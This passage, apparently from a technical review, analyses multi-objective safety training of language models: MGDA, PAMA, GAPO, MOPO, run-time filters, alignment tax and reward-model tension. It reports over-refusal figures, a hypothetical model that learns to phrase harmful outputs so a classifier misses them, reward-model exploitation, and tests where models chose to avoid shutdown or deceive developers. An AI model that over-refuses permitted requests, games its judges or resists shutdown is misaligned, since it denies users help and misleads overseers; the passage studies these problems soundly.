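If the objectives are smooth enough, every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the reverse is false for two reasons. First, gradients describe only small changes, so a stationary model may be only locally optimal while a very different model is better on every objective. Second, a model is Pareto stationary whenever one objective has zero gradient, however bad its other scores are. For example, if a model refuses every prompt and its harmlessness can't go any higher, the gradient of harmlessness is zero. Putting all the weight on harmlessness then makes the weighted sum of gradients zero, so the model is Pareto stationary. But another model that refuses only dangerous requests could be just as harmless and far more helpful, and would therefore dominate it.

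In 2012 Jean-Antoine Désidéri published the basic method for reaching such points, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). At each step it finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. If that vector's length is zero, the point is stationary. Otherwise a small step along the vector improves every objective. Suppose a language model has only two parameters, with gradients (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. Weighting these by about 0.23 and 0.77 gives the shortest average, (0.15, 0.77). A small step along it improves both objectives at the same rate, 0.62 per unit of step size.

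### PAMA

MGDA requires a lot of computation for language models because it compares every pair of gradients, and each gradient has one entry per parameter. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) estimate that this takes about $10^{12}$ operations for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. Their algorithm, PAMA, computes its weights from one number per objective, the advantage $A_i$, which measures how far a response's score on objective $i$ exceeds the program's estimate of the expected score. PAMA repeats four steps.

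1. **Write and score.** The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and each reward model scores the responses.
2. **Drop negative advantages.** The program calculates the advantages and replaces any below zero with zero.
3. **Combine the objectives.** It chooses the weights that minimise $\bigl(\sum_i c_i A_i\bigr)^2$. No search is necessary, because the weighted average can take any value between the smallest and the largest advantage, and the one closest to zero is the smallest. The combined advantage is therefore

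$$s^* = \min_i \; \max(A_i, 0).$$

4. **Update the model.** The program makes the response more likely in proportion to $s^*$, unless training has already raised its probability beyond a set limit.

A response with advantages of 3 and 0.5 counts as 0.5, and one with advantages of 3 and −1 counts as 0. PAMA therefore needs little enough computation to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

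He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point if the gradients change smoothly, the steps are small and the rewards are bounded. But their theorem applies to the objectives after step 2 has removed the negative advantages, and a point can be stationary for these without being stationary for the original objectives. Suppose a model gives three responses equally often: a thorough one that scores (3, 0), a cautious one that scores (0, 3) and a meaningless one that scores (0, 0). The average is (1, 1), so the advantages are (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1), and each response is below average on at least one objective. If the program applies the formula to each response separately, as the published pseudocode seems to do, all three contribute nothing to the update and training stops, even though dropping the meaningless response would raise the average to (1.5, 1.5).

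The experiments are also weaker evidence about safety than the title suggests. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the objectives were to write positive film reviews and long ones, and PAMA beat MGDA-UB (an approximate version of MGDA) and the weighted sum on both. On LLaMA-2 7B, the objectives were harmlessness and length, and He and Maghsudi didn't measure helpfulness.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward | Approximate characters |
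|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 | 1,270 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 | 750 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 | 440 |

Across the three methods, each gain in harmlessness comes with shorter responses, so none dominates another. He and Maghsudi nevertheless write that PAMA balances the two objectives while the others struggle. They used only one random seed for this model, so another run might have given a different order.

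### GAPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, kept the gradients but changed their lengths. They object that MGDA improves every objective at the same rate, even when one is nearly as good as it can be and another has far to go. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power of its length,

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{\nabla J_i}{|\nabla J_i|^p},$$

with $p$ equal to 1 or 2, and then finds the shortest weighted average as before. They prove that the direction still improves every objective, and that, when every objective gets some weight, each improves in proportion to $|\nabla J_i|^p$. The table shows what happens to the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1).

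| Method | Direction | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | (0.08, 0.12) | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Li and colleagues reason that a long gradient marks an objective with more room to improve, but it may also just mean that one reward model scores on a larger scale. With $p = 1$ the scale doesn't matter, because every gradient is rescaled to length 1. With $p = 2$, as with plain MGDA, changing the scale changes the update direction. To save memory, the program uses only the gradients of the network's last layer, so in practice the proof doesn't cover the effect of changing the other layers.

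#### The model that refused most prompts

The researchers trained versions of Mistral-7B with different methods and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Harmlessness is the negative of the cost score. These results are for test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used in training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
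| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, but nothing in the table dominates it, so it is on the measured front, along with the helpfulness-only model and both versions of GAPO. Both versions dominate MGDA, Safe RLHF and the model before RLHF. Li and colleagues rank the methods by the plain average of the two scores, which puts GAPO first. Equal weights are arbitrary because the scores have no common unit, but GAPO with $p = 1$ has the highest weighted sum whenever harmlessness gets between about 15% and 74% of the weight.

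Safe RLHF's row shows the weakness of limiting only the average cost. Its average was −1.83, well below the limit of zero, yet nearly a third of its responses were harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the limit, so the multiplier soon fell and training stopped pushing the model toward harmlessness. A stricter limit would probably have produced a safer model. The comparison tests Safe RLHF at only one limit, so it doesn't show that the method's whole Pareto front is worse.

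On prompts from Anthropic's dataset, which the researchers didn't use for training, GAPO with $p = 1$ scored 12.56 on helpfulness and the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44, so a model trained for one objective isn't always the best at it. These scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, so a model may have learned to exploit their errors. As a partial check, the researchers had GPT-4o compare responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones, and GAPO with $p = 1$ again did better than Safe RLHF.

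#### Choosing a balance

GAPO produces a single model. A variant called P-GAPO lets users choose the trade-off by scaling each gradient to a length of 1, then adding them with the user's preferences as weights. Unlike GAPO, it does not guarantee that every objective improves. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the gradients in the example give the direction (0.66, 0.14), which lowers harmlessness. Unless the weights are equal, the final model also depends partly on when training stops, a problem shared with Spoor and colleagues' rescaled multipliers.

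Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with the weighted sum and rewarded soups, using weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on helpfulness. P-GAPO did better than the weighted sum in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods dominated every model from rewarded soups. The soups averaged the two single-objective models in the table, one of which refuses most prompts while the other usually gives harmful responses. These two models have probably moved too far apart for averaging to work well. However, rewarded soups needed only two training runs, while each of the other methods needed four.

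### Thresholds on preferences

A developer may prefer to state a requirement, such as a minimum standard of harmlessness, and get as much helpfulness as possible within it. MOPO, an algorithm in Akhil Agnihotri's thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, applies the epsilon-constraint method to people's preferences:

$$\max_\pi \; J_1(\pi) - \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \ge b_k \text{ for } k = 2, \dots, m,$$

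where $J_k$ measures how well the policy's responses satisfy people's preferences on objective $k$, and $b_k$ is the threshold for that objective. Each update has a closed form, and Agnihotri describes the algorithm as suitable for models with billions of parameters.

The thesis also describes the relaxed logarithmic barrier, a smooth substitute for a hard constraint. This penalty stays small while the policy meets the threshold and grows quickly when it doesn't. As a parameter falls from 1 to 0.01, the penalty becomes sharper, until it is almost zero when the threshold is met and very large when it is missed. Starting with a gentler penalty lets an optimiser follow a gradient early on, when the policy may still be far from meeting its thresholds.

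### Filtering responses at run time

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for setting several filters at once. The filters run in order of priority. Filter $j$ assigns the response a score $S_j$, such as an estimate of how unsafe the response is, and compares that score with a threshold $t_j$. The first score above its threshold triggers an action, such as a refusal. A response that passes every filter goes to the user unchanged.

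Each action has a cost $V_j$, such as the annoyance of a refusal, and each filter has a budget $b_j$ for its expected cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_j \cdot \mathbf{1}(S_1 \le t_1, \dots, S_{j-1} \le t_{j-1}, \; S_j > t_j)\bigr] \le b_j.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the conditions in brackets hold and 0 otherwise. Lowering a threshold catches more responses and uses more of the budget, so the program picks the lowest threshold the budget allows.

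To set the thresholds, the program needs a calibration set of earlier prompts and responses. Suppose there are 500 of these, a refusal costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. Placing the threshold so that exactly 50 calibration responses exceed it would use the whole budget on those 500, but might exceed it on new prompts. The program therefore counts the next response as if it will certainly trigger the filter, and requires

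$$\frac{\text{number above the threshold} + 1}{501} \le 0.1.$$

This allows 49 responses above the threshold, so the threshold is the 50th-highest score. If the new prompt is the same kind as the other 500 and no scores tie, its response is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 501st. The chance that it is among the top 50, and so above the threshold, is 50/501, or 9.98%. The second filter is harder to set, because the first threshold determines how many responses reach it. The program sets the second threshold as if the first were slightly higher than it is, which leaves room for error.

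#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee keeps the expected loss from each filter's refusals within its budget, but it does not limit the harm in the responses that get through. If 20% of a model's responses were harmful and the budget allowed refusals for only 10% of prompts, even a perfect score would let half the harmful responses pass. A developer who wants to limit harm has to measure it among the responses that pass and raise the budget if there is too much. The guarantee also depends on new prompts resembling the calibration set, so it would no longer hold if many users began trying to get around the filters.

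Joshi and colleagues tested three filters on Alpaca-7B, with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. A safety classifier supplied the first two scores, one for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. All three filters led to the same short refusal. The researchers varied each budget from 10% to 50% of the largest cost and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The three costs stayed close to their targets.

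MultiRisk also did better than an existing method, Learn then Test, on its objective, which is to minimize the expected unhelpfulness of the responses that pass. But the objective counts a refused response as zero and every other response as zero or more, so refusing more responses can never raise it. The lower value shows that MultiRisk used its budgets more fully, but it doesn't show that users got more help.

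## How far the trade-off in language models can be reduced

Training a language model to refuse more requests usually makes it safer but less helpful, which moves it along the Pareto front. Better training may produce a model that dominates the old one, for example by being safer and at least as helpful, which moves the measured front outwards. If the new model is safer but less helpful, the developer may have only chosen another point on the same front.

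A measured front can move outwards either because earlier training fell short of the true front or because the developer started from a better model, which makes better policies reachable. Several recent papers report outward moves, and most of these moves seem to come from better training.

### The alignment tax

Safety training can lower a model's scores on tests that have little to do with safety, such as general knowledge or following instructions about format. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

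$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model afterwards.

They attribute part of the tax to conflicting gradients, and their method, OGPSA, removes the part of each safety update that conflicts. The program computes gradients on small samples of ordinary tasks, finds perpendicular unit vectors $u_j$ that span them, and subtracts those directions from the safety gradient $g$:

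$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients (4, 0) for general ability and (−1, 1) for safety. A small step along the safety gradient raises safety by 2 per unit of step size and lowers ability by 4. Removing the part of the safety gradient that lies along the ability gradient leaves (0, 1). A small step in this direction raises safety by only 1 per unit of step size but leaves ability unchanged. This holds only for small steps and the sampled abilities.

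Sun and colleagues tested the method on two models that had already been through their developers' own training, so their results show the loss in general ability from further safety training. The table gives the average score on their four safety tests and the average on their six general tests, after fine-tuning on example answers followed by DPO. "Averaging" refers to taking the average of the model's parameters before and after this training.

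| Model | Training | Safety | General ability | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.7 | 49.3 | – |
| | Ordinary | 79.7 | 43.1 | 6.3 |
| | Averaging | 72.7 | 48.2 | 1.1 |
| | OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 55.8 | 56.9 | – |
| | Ordinary | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| | Averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 2.4 |
| | OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

OGPSA recovered about 77% of the lost ability on Llama and 63% on Qwen. On Llama it dominates ordinary training, though its lead in safety is small enough to be chance. On Qwen it scores 3.2 points higher than ordinary training on ability but 0.6 points lower on safety. Averaging also recovers ability, but it lowers safety by 7 points on Llama and 11 on Qwen, so compared with ordinary training it looks more like a move along the Pareto front.

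The results on individual tests are more mixed. On Llama, OGPSA raised the score on a test of stereotypes from 73 to 88 but lowered the score on WildChat, another safety test, from 59 to 46. If each test counts as a separate objective, neither model dominates the other.

The paper's headline figure, an "average gain" that rises from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen, is a poor measure of the improvement. It averages the percentage changes on all ten tests, so tests with low starting scores count heavily. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions on which the score rose from 0.53% to 3.03%. Sun and colleagues advise against relying on the average alone.

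A further experiment supports Sun and colleagues' view that conflicting gradients contribute to the tax. Ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 1.57%. Protecting only a direction computed from helpfulness data brought it back to 1.94%, while protecting one computed from truthfulness data brought it back to 3.17%. If the tax came only from training too hard, the choice of direction should have made little difference. Sun and colleagues don't claim that conflicting gradients explain the whole tax, and they list poor data and badly calibrated refusals among other possible causes.

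### The most reward for a given change

Developers often use KL divergence to measure how far a trained model is from the starting model, and treat that distance as a rough stand-in for the ability the model might lose. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the most reward that any training method can gain within a given distance.

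As in DPO, the formula for the best policy $\pi_\beta$ under a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z$ is a constant for each prompt. Averaging this equation over the trained model's responses gives its expected reward, and averaging it over the starting model's responses gives the starting reward. The constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

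$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\bigl[\text{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\bigr].$$

In the locked-car example, if harmlessness is the only reward and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy suggests a locksmith 88% of the time. The expected score rises by 0.76, and the two divergences are 0.33 and 0.43. No policy whose first divergence is at most 0.33 can gain more.

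The same gain can be written as a covariance over the starting model's responses. An engineer can therefore estimate the limit before training by sampling responses, scoring them, and weighting each one in proportion to $\exp(R/\beta)$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of $\beta$ need more.

They then used a safety task and a summarising task to compare three methods with the limit. Best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, came close to the limit at every distance. PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares responses to the same prompt, stayed well below it, even though the researchers tried many settings and reported the best runs.

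Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning has a structural limitation. One possible reason is that training also changes things that earn no reward. Suppose the model can word each of the two responses about the car formally or casually, and all four versions start out equally likely. A model that always suggests a locksmith is at a distance of log 2, or 0.69, if it uses both wordings equally often, but log 4, or 1.39, if it is always formal, for the same reward. Best-of-$N$ avoids this extra distance because it selects only by score, so responses with equal scores keep their original proportions. PPO and GRPO, by contrast, adjust parameters that affect wording and content together.

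Best-of-$N$ takes a lot of compute, since a model with $N = 64$ writes 64 responses for every one that the user sees. But its results show that PPO and GRPO achieve less reward than they could, so better training could move the measured front outwards without a better starting model. The experiments used one reward at a time, but an engineer could apply the same formula to each weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards.

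### Changing the starting model

The limit depends on what the starting model tends to write. If a good response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, always giving it requires a distance of log 1,000, or 6.9. If earlier training raises that probability to 1 in 10, the distance falls to 2.3. A developer can therefore shift the limit by changing pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

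In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The unmodified model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. When most text about AI was instead removed from the training data, the rate was 31%.

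The researchers had written thousands of documents about situations like those in each of these questions, so the 9% partly reflects training on similar situations. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions, which is better evidence because they wrote no documents for it. The difference remained after identical fine-tuning. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the first set were then 34% and 9%. But the test only measures how models choose between two described actions, which is easier than behaving well during a long task.

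The modified models lost at most 4 percentage points on average over seven tests of ability. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's score by only 5.1 points in the gradient projection experiments, which used different tests. Where the modified model is safer and slightly less able, neither model dominates the other. To show that their method moves the Pareto frontier outward, the researchers would need to show that later training alone can't bring the rate down to 9% while losing less than 4 points. The method at least takes little compute to try, because adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit.

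### Tension inside reward models

Some of the conflict may arise before anyone trains the language model, in the reward model that scores its responses. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* compares small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, on its harmlessness data and on both. The researchers used six base models with between about 100 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each with three random seeds, which gives

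$$6 \times 3 \times 3 = 54 \text{ reward models}.$$

In each test, a reward model has to score the better response above one or more worse ones. The next table gives the average percentage of correct choices over 8 harmlessness tasks and 17 helpfulness tasks.

| Trained for | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 71 | 44 |
| Helpfulness | 31 | 51 |
| Both | 61 | 50 |

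The researchers stress that the combined models often do worse than the specialised ones, but the combined models are a good compromise. None of the three rows dominates another, and the combined models score only about 1 point lower on helpfulness than the models specialised for it, while scoring 30 points higher on harmlessness. An engineer who picked one of the specialised models at random for each comparison could match the combined models' helpfulness score only with a harmlessness score in the mid-30s.

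The gap also shrinks with model size in the SmolLM2 family, but not in the GPT-2 family. On held-out examples from the training data, the combined version of the smallest SmolLM2 model scored about 6 points below the specialised versions, compared with 4 points for the middle size and 1 for the largest. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger reward models handled both aims better, so the tension may be weaker in the much larger models that developers use than in these small ones.

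Each specialised model usually does best on its own tasks, but there are exceptions. Helpfulness models were better at recognising when a model should answer an alarming but harmless question. Harmlessness models were better on helpfulness tests with deceptive wrong answers, scoring 74% on one of them against 23% for the helpfulness models. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness against deception. But on a standard test of instruction following, the harmlessness models chose correctly only 16% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model that gives low scores to polished, eager answers would show the same pattern, because such answers are usually right on the standard test and wrong on the deceptive one.

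To look for a cause, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons that were most active for each aim. Of all the neurons in either set, about 50% were in both, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by at most about 1 point.

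They also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the combined one. On harmlessness tasks, the two substitutions tended to change the combined model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the aims compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero, so the evidence for competition there is weak.

### A claimed ceiling

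Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the trade-off to the training prompts. They argue that if a prompt asks only for something harmful, no response can score well on both safety and helpfulness, and that a model trained on such prompts learns to refuse at the expense of helpfulness.

The researchers had a model write 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. Sampling more responses barely changed the spread of helpfulness scores, and on harmful prompts more than 30% of responses got the lowest score. The researchers then trained models on the best and worst of these responses, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Regardless of how many responses had been sampled, the trained models were more than 99% harmless, but their answers beat the starting model's in only 53% to 54% of helpfulness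 comparisons.

One remedy, MORA, combines a harmful request with an ordinary one. A user might ask in one message how to fix a bicycle puncture and how to break into a neighbour's car.

1. A language model writes four natural versions of the combined request.
2. The model in training answers each version eight times.
3. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores it.
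4. The program drops versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, it keeps the one with the largest gap in score between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and trains on that pair.

So the model can learn to help with the puncture and decline to help with the car. The table compares MORA with three methods that didn't use rewritten prompts.

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness comparisons won |
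|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA dominates all three, so the measured front moved outwards. The claim about a ceiling is weaker. In a separate experiment with the same dataset, where helpfulness had seemed to stop at 54%, an existing method called OrthAlign won 69% of comparisons while giving harmless responses 91% of the time. OrthAlign reduced harmlessness somewhat, but the original prompts evidently allowed helpfulness well above 54%.

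The argument also rests on a confusion between training prompts and test prompts. When someone asks for help with a burglary, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, whatever the training data. The true Pareto front depends on the requests users or testers make, and better training prompts can only bring a model closer to it.

Helpfulness and harmlessness have little chance to conflict in these tests. Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary ones. A model that could always tell the two kinds of request apart could score nearly perfectly on both. In another experiment, adding up to 5,000 combined prompts raised helpfulness to 73% and kept harmlessness above 97%. That result fits their explanation, but some of the gain might come from the additional data.

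### Refusing harmless requests

Users notice the downside of safety most when a model refuses a reasonable request. A model that refused everything would score 100% on AdvBench, so a test also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a set of prompts from 2024, includes both these and dangerous requests.

The reward model study used XSTest to check whether each model preferred a refusal or an answer when it should.

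| Trained for | Correctly prefers refusal | Correctly prefers an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 99% | 6% |
| Helpfulness | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 86% | 64% |

A language model trained only on the first kind of reward model would learn to refuse almost any request containing an alarming word. The combined models are far better, but they still score a refusal higher for more than a third of the harmless requests.

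Making a model less cautious overall doesn't reduce the trade-off. When the researchers switched off the most active neurons in the harmlessness models, correct preferences for answering rose by 27 points and correct preferences for refusal fell by the same amount. This only moved the models along the Pareto front. Moving the front outward requires the model to get better at telling requests it should answer from those it should refuse, or to find a better response than a full answer or a flat refusal.

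OpenAI tried the second approach in 2025 with safe completions, a training method introduced with GPT-5. Earlier training had taught its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. With safe completions, OpenAI evaluates the response instead, so the model should be as helpful as it can without giving unsafe details.

Suppose full instructions for opening a locked car have a helpfulness of 10 and an expected harm of 8, while a refusal scores 0 on both. A third response, which explains how to prove ownership to a locksmith and what the job should cost, has a helpfulness of 6 and an expected harm of 1. A model that can only give full instructions or refuse has the same expected harm if it gives the instructions one time in eight, but its average helpfulness is then only 1.25. The third response dominates this mixture, but such a model never gives it.

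### When the judges are wrong

The main objection to all these results is that both axes of the plot are scores from imperfect judges, so a front can move outwards while the model's behaviour gets worse.

Suppose that 100 of one model's 1,000 responses are harmful and a classifier catches 90 of them. A second model, trained against the same classifier, gives 150 harmful responses out of 1,000, but it has learned to phrase them so that the classifier catches only 40. If the two are equally helpful, the second model dominates the first on the plot because its measured harm rate is 4% rather than 9%, even though its actual harm rate is 15% rather than 10%.

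Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how strong training makes this worse. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error $e$, the best policy for that score multiplies each response's probability by an extra factor of

$$\exp(e/\beta).$$

If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, that response becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to correctly scored ones when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. A weak penalty (small $\beta$) lets the model move far from its starting point, and much of that movement may be towards responses the reward model overrates.

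Averaging several reward models reduces the loss of true reward if their errors are independent and average to zero. The loss then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the models share. If the people whose comparisons trained the models all preferred confident answers, every model will overrate confidence.

MORA's harmlessness result is especially open to this objection, because Llama-Guard both selected the training answers and judged the final test. A different judge, or people who hadn't seen the training data, would give stronger evidence. Deliberate attacks are another check. When Sun and colleagues attacked Qwen with automatically optimised prompts, the attack succeeded on 54% of requests after ordinary DPO and 24% with OGPSA. This makes it less likely that OGPSA merely hid unsafe behaviour from the usual tests, though the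 result covers only one kind of attack.

A developer can also set a limit on measured harm and refuse to release any model that exceeds it, however helpful the model is. The developer then doesn't have to decide how much safety to give up for a given gain in usefulness, but the limit still depends on the accuracy of the tests. If the limit is one violation per 1,000 tasks and the tests miss a fifth of violations, a model measured at the limit has a true rate of 1.25 per 1,000. The developer would have to set the measured limit at 0.8 per 1,000 to keep the true rate from exceeding one.
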